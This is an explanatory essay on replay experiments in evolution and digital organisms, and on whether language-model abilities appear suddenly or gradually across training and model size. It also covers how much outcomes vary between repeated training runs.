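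The ancestor could evolve the trait, even though the replay found no Cit+ mutants among 8.4 trillion cells. Van Hofwegen and colleagues later obtained weak Cit+ mutants from the same strain within weeks. The cells in their cultures probably had more opportunity to divide and gain a second mutation than cells starving on a plate. A replay measures the chance of an outcome under particular conditions, and changing those conditions can greatly change that chance.

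### Potentiation as a probability

Let *P*(*t*) be the probability that an outcome occurs by the end of a run, given the state of the population at time *t*:

*P*(*t*) = Pr(outcome | state at *t*)

If *k* of *n* reruns from that state produce the outcome, the estimate of *P*(*t*) is *k*/*n*. Potentiation is a rise in *P*, although Ferguson, Lalejini and others also use the word for *P* itself.

With few reruns, the estimate is rough. Its standard error is √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*n*), or 7 percentage points for 50 reruns when *P* is one half. If every rerun fails, the estimate is zero, but the true value could be as high as about 3/*n*, by the same reasoning that gave the limit for the ancestor. This approximation is poor for very small *n*, and the exact limit for six failures out of six is 39%. The flasks from any one early starting point in 2008 therefore provide very little evidence unless they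 are pooled with flasks from other starting points.

At any point in a run, *P* equals the average of the values it could take next, weighted by how likely each is. So *P* does not rise on average as runs go on, because rises in some runs balance falls in others. But researchers usually replay a run because it succeeded, and in any successful run *P* must climb from its starting value to 100%. Since that climb is guaranteed, the informative result is its timing, because *P* could rise gradually or almost all at once.

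To find a sudden rise, researchers start with widely spaced points, look for the interval where the success rate changes most, and run more replays inside it. Suppose a lineage has 1,000 steps and each point needs 50 replays. Testing every step would take 50,000 replays. Testing every fiftieth step takes about 1,000, and testing each step in the interval with the largest change takes another 2,500. The search can miss a large rise if a large fall in the same interval cancels it out. Ferguson points out that, for the same reason, a search that repeatedly halves the interval can fail to find the largest jump.

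### Other replays with microbes

The outcome of a replay can also be a quantity. In *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues studied four clones from generation 500 of one LTEE population. Two came from the lineage that later took over, and two from lineages that died out. At that point, the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. If the gap had stayed the same, the winners would have gone extinct within about 350 generations.

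The winners might have been lucky, or they might have had more room to improve. Woods and colleagues started ten new populations from each clone and let them evolve for 883 generations, about as long as the two groups had coexisted in the original flask. Descendants of the eventual winners ended up about 2.1% fitter on average than descendants of the losers. The eventual winners only had better odds, since some descendants of the losers still beat some of theirs.

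Woods and colleagues also found part of the reason. Mutations in *spoT*, a gene that regulates many others, appeared in 6 of 20 evolved clones from the winning side and in none of 20 from the losing side. Inserting a *spoT* mutation directly gave a large benefit to a winner and no significant benefit to a loser. The losers had an earlier mutation in the gene *topA* that helped them at the time but cancelled most or all of the benefit of changing *spoT*. Because the eventual losers were fitter at generation 500, ranking the lineages by fitness at that point would have predicted the wrong winner.

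Blount and colleagues describe a replay by Meyer and colleagues (2012) in which *E. coli* evolved alongside phage lambda, a virus that attaches to a particular molecule on the surface of the bacteria. Some viruses evolved the ability to attach to a different molecule, and the replays showed that this depended on mutations in the bacteria. For an outcome like this, the state at time *t* has to include the surroundings as well as the population of interest.

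Turner and colleagues (2015) replayed the part of Ara−3's history in which the remaining Cit− cells died out. According to Ferguson, the extinction did not recur in any of the replays. It may have happened by chance, or it may have depended on something the restarted populations lacked.

### Learning in digital organisms

Replays with microbes are too slow to test every step of a lineage, but software replays are fast enough to do so. Avida is a platform for digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time. A program that performs a task well gets more processor time and so leaves more copies. Ferguson and Ofria (2023) used Avida to study associative learning, a rare and fairly complex trait, in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*.

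In their task, each organism follows a path and reads a number at every step that indicates whether to go forward, left or right. The numbers for left and right are different for every organism, so organisms cannot inherit them. To do the task perfectly, an organism has to store the number it reads at the first turn and compare later numbers with it, which is a simple form of associative learning. Of 200 populations that started from the same ancestor, 16 evolved this ability. Most of the others evolved only to guess and then correct their mistakes.

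Ferguson and Ofria replayed four of the successful lineages, first from every fiftieth step and then from each step in the interval with the largest rise. They started 50 reruns from each point and gave each the time that had remained in the original run.

In one lineage, a single harmful mutation raised the chance of learning by 64 percentage points. Before it, the program told the turns apart by checking whether one number was less than another, which worked only when the numbers happened to be in the right order. The mutation made the program check whether they were equal instead. At first, this ruined the program's navigation and erased its partial learning. The next mutation repaired some of the damage, and another, six steps after the harmful one, made the program much fitter than ever before. Reliable learning appeared 26 steps after the harmful mutation.

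In another lineage, *P* passed 50% at step 432, sank to about 20% by step 480 and then jumped to 92% at step 484, although learning did not appear until step 537. Ferguson and Ofria attributed the fall to mutations that broke code that stored the number for a left turn. Nothing used the stored number yet, so breaking this code did not make the program less fit.

The largest jumps in the other two lineages were 36 and 50 percentage points. Of the four mutational steps behind the largest jumps, one was harmful, one was helpful and two had no effect on fitness at the time. Four lineages are too few to show which of these is typical, and Ferguson and Ofria chose mostly short ones to save computing time.

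Ferguson then tried a harder version of the task, in which only 50 of 4,000 populations evolved learning, and replayed all 50. In each, he found a single step that raised *P* by at least 20 percentage points, with an average of 42 and a maximum of 88. The smallest of these jumps are doubtful, because Ferguson picked the largest of 50 or more noisy differences in each lineage, and nine of the 50 results only just passed the usual significance threshold. But 32 had p-values of 0.001 or less, so large single-step jumps seem to be common in this system.

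The harmful mutation in the earlier study turned out to be unusual. Of the 50 steps with the largest jumps, 28 had no significant effect on fitness, 21 were helpful, and one was slightly harmful. The organism's general strategy stayed the same in 43 of the 50. Ferguson looked for a sign that would identify these steps as they happened but did not find one.

He also replayed ten lineages that never evolved learning. In seven of them, *P* never went above 6%, but in one it reached 46% before falling. Such failures are expected because the averaging property of *P* implies that about half of the populations that reach a 50% chance should go on to fail. A study that replays only successes leaves these populations out.

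### A jump in potentiation with no change in fitness

Ferguson and Lalejini replayed evolution from every generation, which shows most clearly how *P* can change separately from performance. They used genetic programming, a method that evolves computer programs to solve a problem. Each program had to label a whole number as small if it was below 1,000, large if it was above 2,000, and neither otherwise. Each population had 500 programs and evolved for 200 generations. A program's fitness was the percentage of 100 training cases it labeled correctly.

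Of 1,000 populations, three produced a perfect solution, so the chance from a random start was about 0.3%. More than half (529) finished with a best score of exactly 75%. Ferguson and Lalejini reproduced the three successful runs from their original seeds, this time saving the whole population at each generation. They then started 100 reruns with new seeds from each generation up to the solution's appearance.

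In the first population, the best score rose from 48% to 75% at generation 28, but *P* changed little. At generation 39, *P* jumped from 1% to 40% while the best score stayed at 75%, where hundreds of other populations were stuck. With 100 reruns at each point, sampling error could not plausibly explain a difference that large. By generation 57, essentially every rerun succeeded, although the original population did not find the solution until generation 75. Someone tracking only the best score would have missed the increase in *P*.

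The other two populations behaved differently. In one, *P* jumped from 5% to 62% at generation 93, while the best score rose only from 75% to 76%. In the other, the best score climbed to 99% with no lasting rise in *P*, which fell substantially at times. *P* was still low at that point, and shot up at around generation 170, about when the solution arrived. The best score can therefore be a poor guide to *P*.

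### Engineered replays

A replay shows when *P* changed but not what caused the change. If two mutations occurred in the same step, replays from before and after that step measure only their joint effect. To separate their effects, researchers can build versions that never existed, each with just one of the mutations, and start replays from those too. Ferguson and Lalejini call this an engineered replay, their term for any replay from an artificial state or under altered conditions.

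Ferguson did this for the 20 lineages in which the largest jump came from a step with several mutations. A step with *N* mutations has 2ᴺ combinations, and he did 50 reruns for each. In 14 of the 20 cases, one mutation accounted for the jump. In two others, either mutation alone was lethal, and only the pair raised *P*. In a similar test with real bacteria, Jochumsen and colleagues (2016) found that the chance of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* evolving resistance to a given dose of the antibiotic colistin rose from under 5% to over 70% with either of two single mutations.

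A jump in *P* need not come from a new mutation in the successful lineage. In the genetic programming run where *P* jumped from 1% to 40%, the line of programs that led to the solution did not change in that generation. Ferguson and Lalejini do not explain the jump, but a promising program might, for example, have left more copies of itself. In another set of engineered replays, Ferguson kept every organism in a population but shuffled their positions. The shuffling lowered the population's chance of getting through a series of harmful mutations to a better state. Before it, the organisms at the edge of an expanding group had been competing with weak neighbours, which let them survive the harmful mutations for longer.

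### Limits of the method

Replay results depend on how researchers sample the original population. In *Summarizing Populations*, Escondo and Ferguson compared sampling methods on simulated populations of 1,000 organisms, each a string of 20 bits, and judged the methods against reruns from complete copies of a population. Filling the new population with copies of the most common type gave values of *P* that were too low on average, because it left out a rare but promising type. Filling it with copies of members of the lineage that eventually won gave values that were too high, because the rerun began with a whole population of a promising mutant that would normally start as one individual and might well die out. Random samples gave values that were slightly too low on average, and the values varied much more with samples of 1% of the population than with samples of 10%.

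The 2008 replays started from single clones, so by this reasoning they probably understated the chance of Cit+. The Avida replays followed winning lineages and probably overstated the chance of learning. The jump of 64 percentage points, for instance, measures the harmful mutation's effect on a population descended entirely from an organism that had it. In the original population, the mutant first had to survive among fitter competitors. Replaying from a complete copy of the system, such as a full training checkpoint, avoids this problem.

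The length of the replays also affects what their results mean. The flasks in 2008 all ran for about 3,700 generations, so the ancestor had far less time than the 31,000 generations the original population had needed. Digital replays usually run only for the time that remained in the original run. Replays of equal length measure how ready a population is to evolve the capability, while replays limited to the remaining time measure its chance of doing so before the deadline, which shrinks as the deadline approaches even if the population stays the same. Ferguson expects equal-length replays to give lower values for early starting points, which makes it hard to compare his jumps with the much smaller ones in the LTEE.

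Replays are too expensive for many systems. Replaying the three genetic programming runs took more than 36,000 reruns, which was practical only because each was short. Escondo and Ferguson ran 176 million, each taking a fraction of a second. Researchers can save money by using fewer starting points, but they may then miss a brief rise and fall. They can also do fewer reruns from each point, but this widens the error margins.

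Replays are also a way to study past runs. Ferguson and Lalejini warn against using them to steer a run in progress, because measuring *P* takes longer than letting the run finish. Nobody yet knows whether the events that raised *P* in one population would raise it in another. The method also requires an outcome that has already been observed. If no population has ever produced the outcome, reruns from every point will probably fail, giving an estimate of zero whether the true chance is one in a thousand or nil. Replaying the highest-scoring failures and treating further gains in score as progress towards the outcome may not help, because, as Ferguson and Lalejini caution, the potential for a higher score may not indicate the potential for success.

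## What "sudden" means for a trait and for a test score

In a replay experiment, researchers count how often an outcome recurs, so they have to define the outcome. For Cit+ it was a cloudy flask or a colony on a plate, and for a language model it is usually a test score above some level. The definition also affects how sudden the outcome appears.

A change is sudden if most of it takes place in a small part of the period under study. Whether it looks sudden depends on which quantity a researcher plots, against what, and how often they measure it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, used a simple rule to locate a sudden change in a curve *f*. They picked the point *t* that gives the largest value of

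[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

where Δ is a fixed number of training steps. This is the rise just after *t* minus the rise just before it, so the rule finds where the curve accelerates most. It is useful for comparing runs, but it returns a point for any curve, including one from a process that never changes.

### Four causes of a steep curve

A curve can be steep because the mechanism itself changed in a single step. The duplication that switched on *citT* was such a change, since a cell either has the second copy or does not.

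Steady growth can also look sudden when it passes a threshold. A culture that doubles every hour looks clear for most of a day and then turns cloudy within an hour or two.

A metric can hide progress. On a pass-or-fail exam, a student who knows nothing and one who falls a single mark short both fail, so a student who improves steadily seems to become competent suddenly.

Finally, the measurements can be too far apart. If a developer tests only two checkpoints, any improvement between them looks like a jump.

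These causes often occur together, but they have different remedies. Testing more often helps when measurements are widely spaced, and a finer score helps when the metric is crude. Neither will make a real jump in the underlying mechanism look gradual.

### Twenty correct steps in a row

Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right to complete it. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it completes the task with probability *p*²⁰.

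| Accuracy per step | Average errors in 20 steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 67% |

If a task has 20 steps and every step must be correct, raising accuracy per step from 0.80 to 0.98 raises the success rate from about 1% to 67%, while the average number of errors falls steadily from 4 to 0.4. A small test exaggerates this contrast. On a test of 100 such tasks, a model with accuracy of 0.80 per step has a 31% chance of completing none of them, and a model at 0.70 has a 92% chance, so a score of zero is a poor measure of how close a model is to succeeding.

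Counting errors is better for forecasting, but the success rate may be closer to what matters for safety. If breaking into a network takes 20 steps, an attacker gains little from a model that reliably completes only 15. So a jump that comes entirely from all-or-nothing scoring can be a real jump in danger. This is less true if the attacker can retry a failed step or have a person fix it, because a model with lower accuracy per step is then already useful.

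### A variant that starts at one in a million

Let *x* be a variant's share of a population and *s* its growth advantage per step. In logistic growth, the ratio of the variant to everything else grows exponentially:

*x*(*t*)/(1 − *x*(*t*)) = [*x*₀/(1 − *x*₀)] × e^(*st*)

If the variant starts at one in a million and has a 10% advantage (*s* = 0.1), it needs about 92 steps to reach 1% and another 92 to reach 99%. Someone who can only detect shares above 1% sees nothing for the first half of the process. The variant's share later rises from 10% to 90% in just 44 steps. Chen and colleagues' rule, with a small Δ, would locate a break at step 125, when the share passes 21%, but the variant's advantage is the same at that step as at every other.

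The same formula applies inside a language model. The model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits. If the right token has one serious competitor and its logit rises at a constant rate relative to the competitor's, its probability follows the same S-shaped curve as the variant's share. So probability can make steady progress look like a jump, even though it has no cutoff. The loss shows early progress more clearly because it is the negative logarithm of the probability and falls at a nearly constant rate while the probability is still tiny.

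### Cit+ before the flask turned cloudy

The logistic example is close to the real case. The first Cit+ duplication had a 2.2% fitness advantage, which works out to about 10% per day because the population grows a hundredfold each day (ln 100 × 0.022 ≈ 0.10). Such a lineage needs three and a half months to reach 1% of the population, but it would take only another three to reach 99%. With samples frozen every 75 days, it could make up 2% of one sample and 98% of the next.

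The flask turned cloudy only after refinement had made the Cit+ trait strong. The first Cit+ cells were too slow to start growing on citrate before the next transfer, so they could have taken over completely without making the flask cloudy. Logistic growth therefore does not explain the cloudiness.

All four causes of a steep curve therefore contributed. The duplication was a real jump, but it happened in a single cell and had a tiny effect. The lineage then had to grow from that one cell, the cloudiness metric did not detect weak growth, and the frozen samples were taken months apart. In 2003, people noticed the effect of early refinement, months after the trait first existed.

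Blount and colleagues later tested the frozen samples with a better metric, a chemical reaction that copies DNA only where two copies of the *citT* stretch lie end to end. This test detects the new arrangement even if the cells barely grow on citrate. But they could design it only because they already knew the mechanism.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument about sudden change in AI concerns model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples in which performance stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. On arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (weights), and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. They argued that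 nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

Wei and colleagues also anticipated the main objection, that requiring an exact match with the right answer could disguise gradual improvement. On six of the tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer was already improving while accuracy was still near chance. They doubted that this fully explained the jumps, since multiple-choice tasks showed them too.

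Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo derived predictions from the objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). If a model gets each token right with probability *p* and the answer has *L* tokens, exact-match accuracy is about *p*ᴸ, as in the 20-step example. The expected number of wrong tokens is about *L*(1 − *p*), which changes smoothly when *p* does. They rescored GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems by the number of tokens that would need correcting, and the jumps disappeared. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

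They also offered an explanation for the jumps on multiple-choice tasks. The usual score is 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so with two options, the score stays at 0 as the right option's probability rises from 10% to 49%. When they rescored LaMDA's results with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth, its jumps disappeared too. Across BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and the usual multiple-choice score.

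This is strong evidence that many of the reported jumps came from the scoring, but the test had weaknesses. Schaeffer and colleagues had only four GPT-3 models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so a sharp rise within that gap would have been hard to tell from a gradual one. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that counting wrong tokens is an odd way to judge arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724, an answer of 2724 is off by 7,000 but has only one wrong token. This is a fair complaint about using the metric to measure arithmetic skill, but the metric may still be good for forecasting.

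Berti and colleagues also object to the cutoff in the BIG-Bench survey. The survey divided the range of scores in a model family by the typical difference in score between neighbouring model sizes, and counted a jump only if the result was above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, so the survey could have missed changes that most people would call sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the reported jumps were mirages, not that real jumps are impossible.

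### What later work has settled

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports a position between the two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that metrics or mixtures of tasks partly explain many reported jumps, but that some jumps reflect real transitions. The best evidence for real transitions comes from measures with no cutoff. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) scored each answer by the largest loss on any of its tokens. Their training runs still split into a successful group and a failing group, although the chance of success usually rose smoothly with model size. On a multiple-choice exam, groups were sometimes visible in the loss but not in the accuracy. Berti and colleagues describe similar evidence from Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into web text and found abrupt changes in how well models learned the facts, even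 when learning was measured by loss.

By contrast, Berti and colleagues report a study by Sun and Wang of thousands of public models, in which none of twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition as model size increased. This need not conflict with the other results, because each benchmark covers many skills and the models differ in design. If many abilities jump at different sizes, the average score can still rise smoothly.

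Averages hide jumps during training in the same way. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested 20 checkpoints from one model on 176 families of puzzles. The model improved on 164 families and never solved a puzzle from 11 of them. On some families it went abruptly from failure to high accuracy, while the overall curve stayed smooth. The study counted only exact matches as correct, and this all-or-nothing scoring may explain some of the abrupt changes.

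That explanation doesn't work for the sudden improvements that Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) found in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* by studying the loss itself. They split the loss into components along different directions in the space of weights and grouped tokens whose losses changed in similar ways. One group consisted of the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some groups improved suddenly on one component while their total loss fell smoothly, so a metric can also hide a jump.

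The overall loss can even improve while a particular ability gets worse. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) gave models unfinished sentences that mention one person once and another twice, where the right continuation is the name mentioned once. For example, "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to" should continue with "Anna". They used Pythia, a family of open models with 154 public checkpoints each. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name only 32% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, but it later recovered to near-perfect accuracy. Its loss on ordinary text fell throughout this period. The public checkpoints around the dip are 1,000 steps apart, so they also studied a separately trained model with a checkpoint every 50 steps and found its low point at step 2,850.

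According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are. They also use the word "emergent" in different senses. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) note in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that some studies use it for sudden jumps and others for any ability that a model was not explicitly trained to have, which could develop slowly. Berti and colleagues summarise the paper as arguing that a test-score curve of any shape cannot show that an ability is emergent in the sense used in physics and biology, and that to show this, researchers need to find an internal mechanism that explains the behaviour.

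### Fast changes inside the network

Induction heads are the clearest example of a mechanism that forms quickly. Most language models are transformers, which contain many attention heads. Each head copies information from some earlier tokens to the current position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads in different layers that continue a repeated pattern. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the pair makes the model more likely to predict B. One head copies information about each token to the position after it. The other, the induction head, uses this information to find the token that followed A last time. This works for any A and B, even random tokens that never appeared together in training.

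Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, visible as a bump in the training loss. During the same period, the models gained most of their in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The researchers measured this ability as the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th, so no pass mark was involved. When they changed the architecture in a way that shifted when induction heads formed, the gain in in-context learning shifted too. The evidence that the heads cause most of the gain is strong for small attention-only models but mainly correlational for large models.

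The timing of a fast change can be predictable. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context length would therefore roughly quadruple that time. It is unclear how well this result carries over to full-sized models, whose training text is far more varied.

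Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar jumps in Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. A steady gain in logits could produce a similar curve, so they also imposed the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump on the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which shows that the earlier checkpoint lacked the right attention patterns but already had nearly everything else the tasks required. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the patterns could have formed gradually within that gap.

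Baherwani and colleagues' smaller experiments avoid both problems. They trained a one-layer transformer to compute 16 output bits, each of which depended on three of 16 input bits. The training loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the model learned which inputs mattered for one more output. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right inputs from the start, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately. The flat periods were therefore the time it took to find the right inputs, since computing the outputs from them was easy.

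Chen and colleagues found a larger example in BERT, an older kind of language model that learns to fill in missing words. Its loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. In that span, certain attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, and soon afterwards the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The jumps remained when the researchers used continuous metrics, and when they plotted the results against the overall size of the weights instead of the number of steps.

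Grokking is a different phenomenon, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later learns the general rule. Suppose a network trains on half the entries in an arithmetic table. It soon gets all of those right but fails on the other half. After much more training, with almost no change in the training loss, its performance on the unseen entries rises sharply. Someone who watched only the training loss would miss this change. Power and colleagues reported grokking in 2022 in networks trained on small algorithmic datasets, and Berti and colleagues cite later work by Abramov and colleagues that produced it on questions requiring several real-world facts.

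In grokking, perhaps only the behaviour changes suddenly. Dahiya and Blondin cite work by Nanda and colleagues that found gradual internal changes underlying this shift. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the general point that a capability can emerge suddenly while its mechanism develops gradually. A sharp rise in performance on unseen examples is therefore weak evidence of a sharp change inside the network.

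Researchers do not yet have a reliable rule for which abilities appear suddenly. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, and found both sudden and gradual learning in a single training run. Features that depend on individual words, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, appeared in a jump, while syntax and meanings spread over several words developed gradually. The paper suggests that a model can learn a word-level feature all at once but has to build the others slowly. This appears to conflict with the BERT result, where syntax appeared suddenly, and with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that relationships between distant tokens produce the jumps. The models and measurements differ, so the conflict may not be real, but it is too early to classify dangerous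 capabilities as sudden or gradual on this basis.

### Jumps over training time and across model sizes

Induction heads, the BERT result and grokking are all changes within one network as it trains. Each point on Wei and colleagues' graphs is a separate finished model, so a jump there is a difference between models rather than a change within one. The 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, for example, were trained separately. The LTEE shows only changes over time, so checkpoints from a single training run are the closer match to its frozen samples.

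Abrupt jumps during training can still produce jumps across model sizes. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models acquire the same ability earlier on average. Suppose a small model would learn a task abruptly at step 100,000 and a larger one at step 60,000, and both runs stop at step 90,000. On a graph of the finished models, the task would seem to require the larger size, although the small model only needed more training. Finished models can also differ sharply when none of them ever jumped, if they all improve gradually but the large ones improve much faster.

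Berti and colleagues describe a study by Du and colleagues that tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters at many points in training. On several exams and sets of maths problems, performance stayed near chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, after which performance rose. The jumps remained when performance was measured with the Brier score. The loss value at which performance began to rise was about the same for all three sizes, which suggests that size matters partly because larger models reach a given loss sooner. Elhady and colleagues found an exception, in which two models with matching loss had very different abilities when the training data differed from the test.

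Developers need to know about both kinds of jump, because performance can improve smoothly within one training run and still jump at the next model size. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, later managed the task at 540 billion parameters.

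## What "contingent" means, and how much repeated runs differ

Researchers saw most of the jumps described so far in only one training run each, so the obvious way to find out whether they would happen again is to repeat the runs. Biologists call an outcome contingent if history could have led to a different one, but they have used the word in two senses, and repeated runs test only one of them.

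### Two senses of contingency

Gould popularised the idea of contingency without defining it. According to Blount and colleagues, his thought experiment sometimes replayed the tape of life from exactly the same conditions and sometimes with a small difference at the start. The philosopher John Beatty found a separate sense of contingency in each version. An outcome is contingent in the unpredictability sense if the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and in the causal-dependence sense if it depended on earlier events that need not have happened.

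Beatty's paper, reprinted in BMSIS's *Evolution chance functional constraints and adaptive paths* (2012), traces the two senses to different sources. Unpredictability comes from random mutations and the order in which they occur, which make the future partly independent of the past. Causal dependence comes from how a lineage's history limits the variation it can produce, which ties the future to the past. Together, they mean that natural selection is not powerful enough to produce the same outcome from every starting point.

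Either sense can hold without the other. If a coin toss on the last day decides whether a run succeeds, the outcome is unpredictable, but no earlier event affects it, and *P*(*t*) stays at 50% until the toss. A process with no randomness has a perfectly predictable outcome, which can still depend on every earlier event. The two explanations for Cit+ differed in a similar way, and the replays were evidence that the population's history mattered.

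Beatty, in *Replaying Life's Tape*, argues that Gould meant more than sensitivity to initial conditions, where a slightly different start leads to a very different end. Eric Desjardins, another philosopher, combines the two senses in the idea of path dependence. A process is path-dependent if it can take several paths from the same start, can end in several ways, and the path it takes affects the probability of each ending. An event on the path may rule out an outcome, make it certain, or only change its odds. *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency* (2014) applies this idea to new species. The founders of a new species need not differ intrinsically from the parent species, as long as they are on a path that leads to a new one. Similarly, bacteria close to evolving Cit+ showed no outward sign of it.

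Most of the evidence on repeated training comes from runs restarted from the beginning, which show how unpredictable an outcome is but not which events during a run changed its odds.

### How repeatable evolution has been

All twelve LTEE populations have evolved higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells. They have also gained helpful mutations in many of the same genes, though rarely at the same DNA letter. But only half evolved much higher mutation rates, and populations with similar fitness in their usual medium differ considerably on other foods.

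Blount and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey of 51 evolution experiments, which covered 17 species. In 35 of the experiments, researchers ran identical populations side by side. These populations usually changed in broadly the same direction, but they differed more in individual traits and genes than in fitness. Cit+ is one exception, and another comes from Collins and Bell, who grew five populations of algae at a high level of carbon dioxide and found that they adapted in two very different ways. The reviewers chose studies for their variety and did not attempt a formal meta-analysis, so their survey cannot be used to estimate what percentage of outcomes are repeatable.

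Selection can also erase earlier differences, as it did in Travisano and colleagues' 1995 experiment with maltose. Fourteen of the surveyed studies tested the effect of different histories in this way, and several found the same convergence in fitness, although genetic differences often remained. Convergence tended to be weaker when populations had lived in more different environments or had been apart for longer, and Travisano's clones had been apart for only 2,000 generations.

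An outcome can depend on history and still be repeatable. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (Zion, Katz and Hershberg, 2024) studied five populations that had received rich food once, in 2015, and nothing since, so the cells lived on the remains of dead ones. The study sequenced 637 clones from the first six years. Among clones with normal mutation rates, about 88.5% of mutations fell in only 5.7% of the genome, in 265 places that had mutated in at least two populations.

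Yet about a third of the repeatedly mutated places were statistically linked to at least one other, meaning that mutations in the two tended to occur together. In most of the linked pairs, the same place always mutated first. This suggests that the later mutation helps only after the earlier one, although an association cannot prove it. If the earlier mutation occurs in nearly every population, the later one can too.

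The environment affects how much history matters. Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025), in *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, deleted a gene that *E. coli* needs to form films at the surface of a liquid. The deletion saved energy, so the modified bacteria initially outcompeted the originals. The researchers then let 24 populations, some with the deletion and some without, evolve for about 215 generations. Half were in well-mixed flasks and half in tubes, where there is more oxygen near the surface. In the tubes, bacteria with the deletion gained only about 4% in fitness, compared with 29% to 40% in the other three groups. A change that helped at first had limited later adaptation, but only in the tubes. Because the researchers made the deletion themselves, the experiment does not show how often populations would evolve into this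 dead end on their own.

### One hundred copies of BERT

Machine-learning researchers can train many copies of a model side by side, each with a different random seed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small output layer and the order of the training examples. On the standard test, they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average.

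McCoy and colleagues then used a test designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. It fails on "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On questions like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, and guessing would give 50%. The copies were reasonably consistent on the test's other five main categories.

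The copies seem to have learned different rules. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful ones used grammar, while the others treated a sentence roughly as an unordered collection of words. The paper also reports that Juneja and colleagues found the two groups in different basins, which are regions of low loss separated by higher loss. Both rules work on most ordinary examples, so the two groups score almost the same on the standard test. In the LTEE, too, populations with similar fitness in the usual medium can differ greatly in fitness on another food.

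Some differences between runs are measurement noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on two sizes of BERT, each fine-tuned 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but this would have been an estimated 0.21 with an unlimited supply of similar questions. The choice of test questions therefore accounted for more than 90% of the variance. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation was real. A small difference between two runs on one test may mean very little, but noise of this size could not produce a range from 0% to 66%.

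### Fifty pretraining runs

Fine-tuning is short, and all of McCoy's copies shared the same pretraining. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the pretraining in *PolyPythias*. They added nine new runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten seeds per size. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the way documents were shuffled into batches, and every run lasted 143,000 steps.

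Average accuracy followed a similar course in almost all runs of a given model size. Two of the 50 runs, both of 410-million-parameter models, had spikes in the loss and sudden drops in performance. This might mean that larger models are less stable, but if two bad runs were scattered at random among the 50, both would involve models of the same size about 18% of the time.

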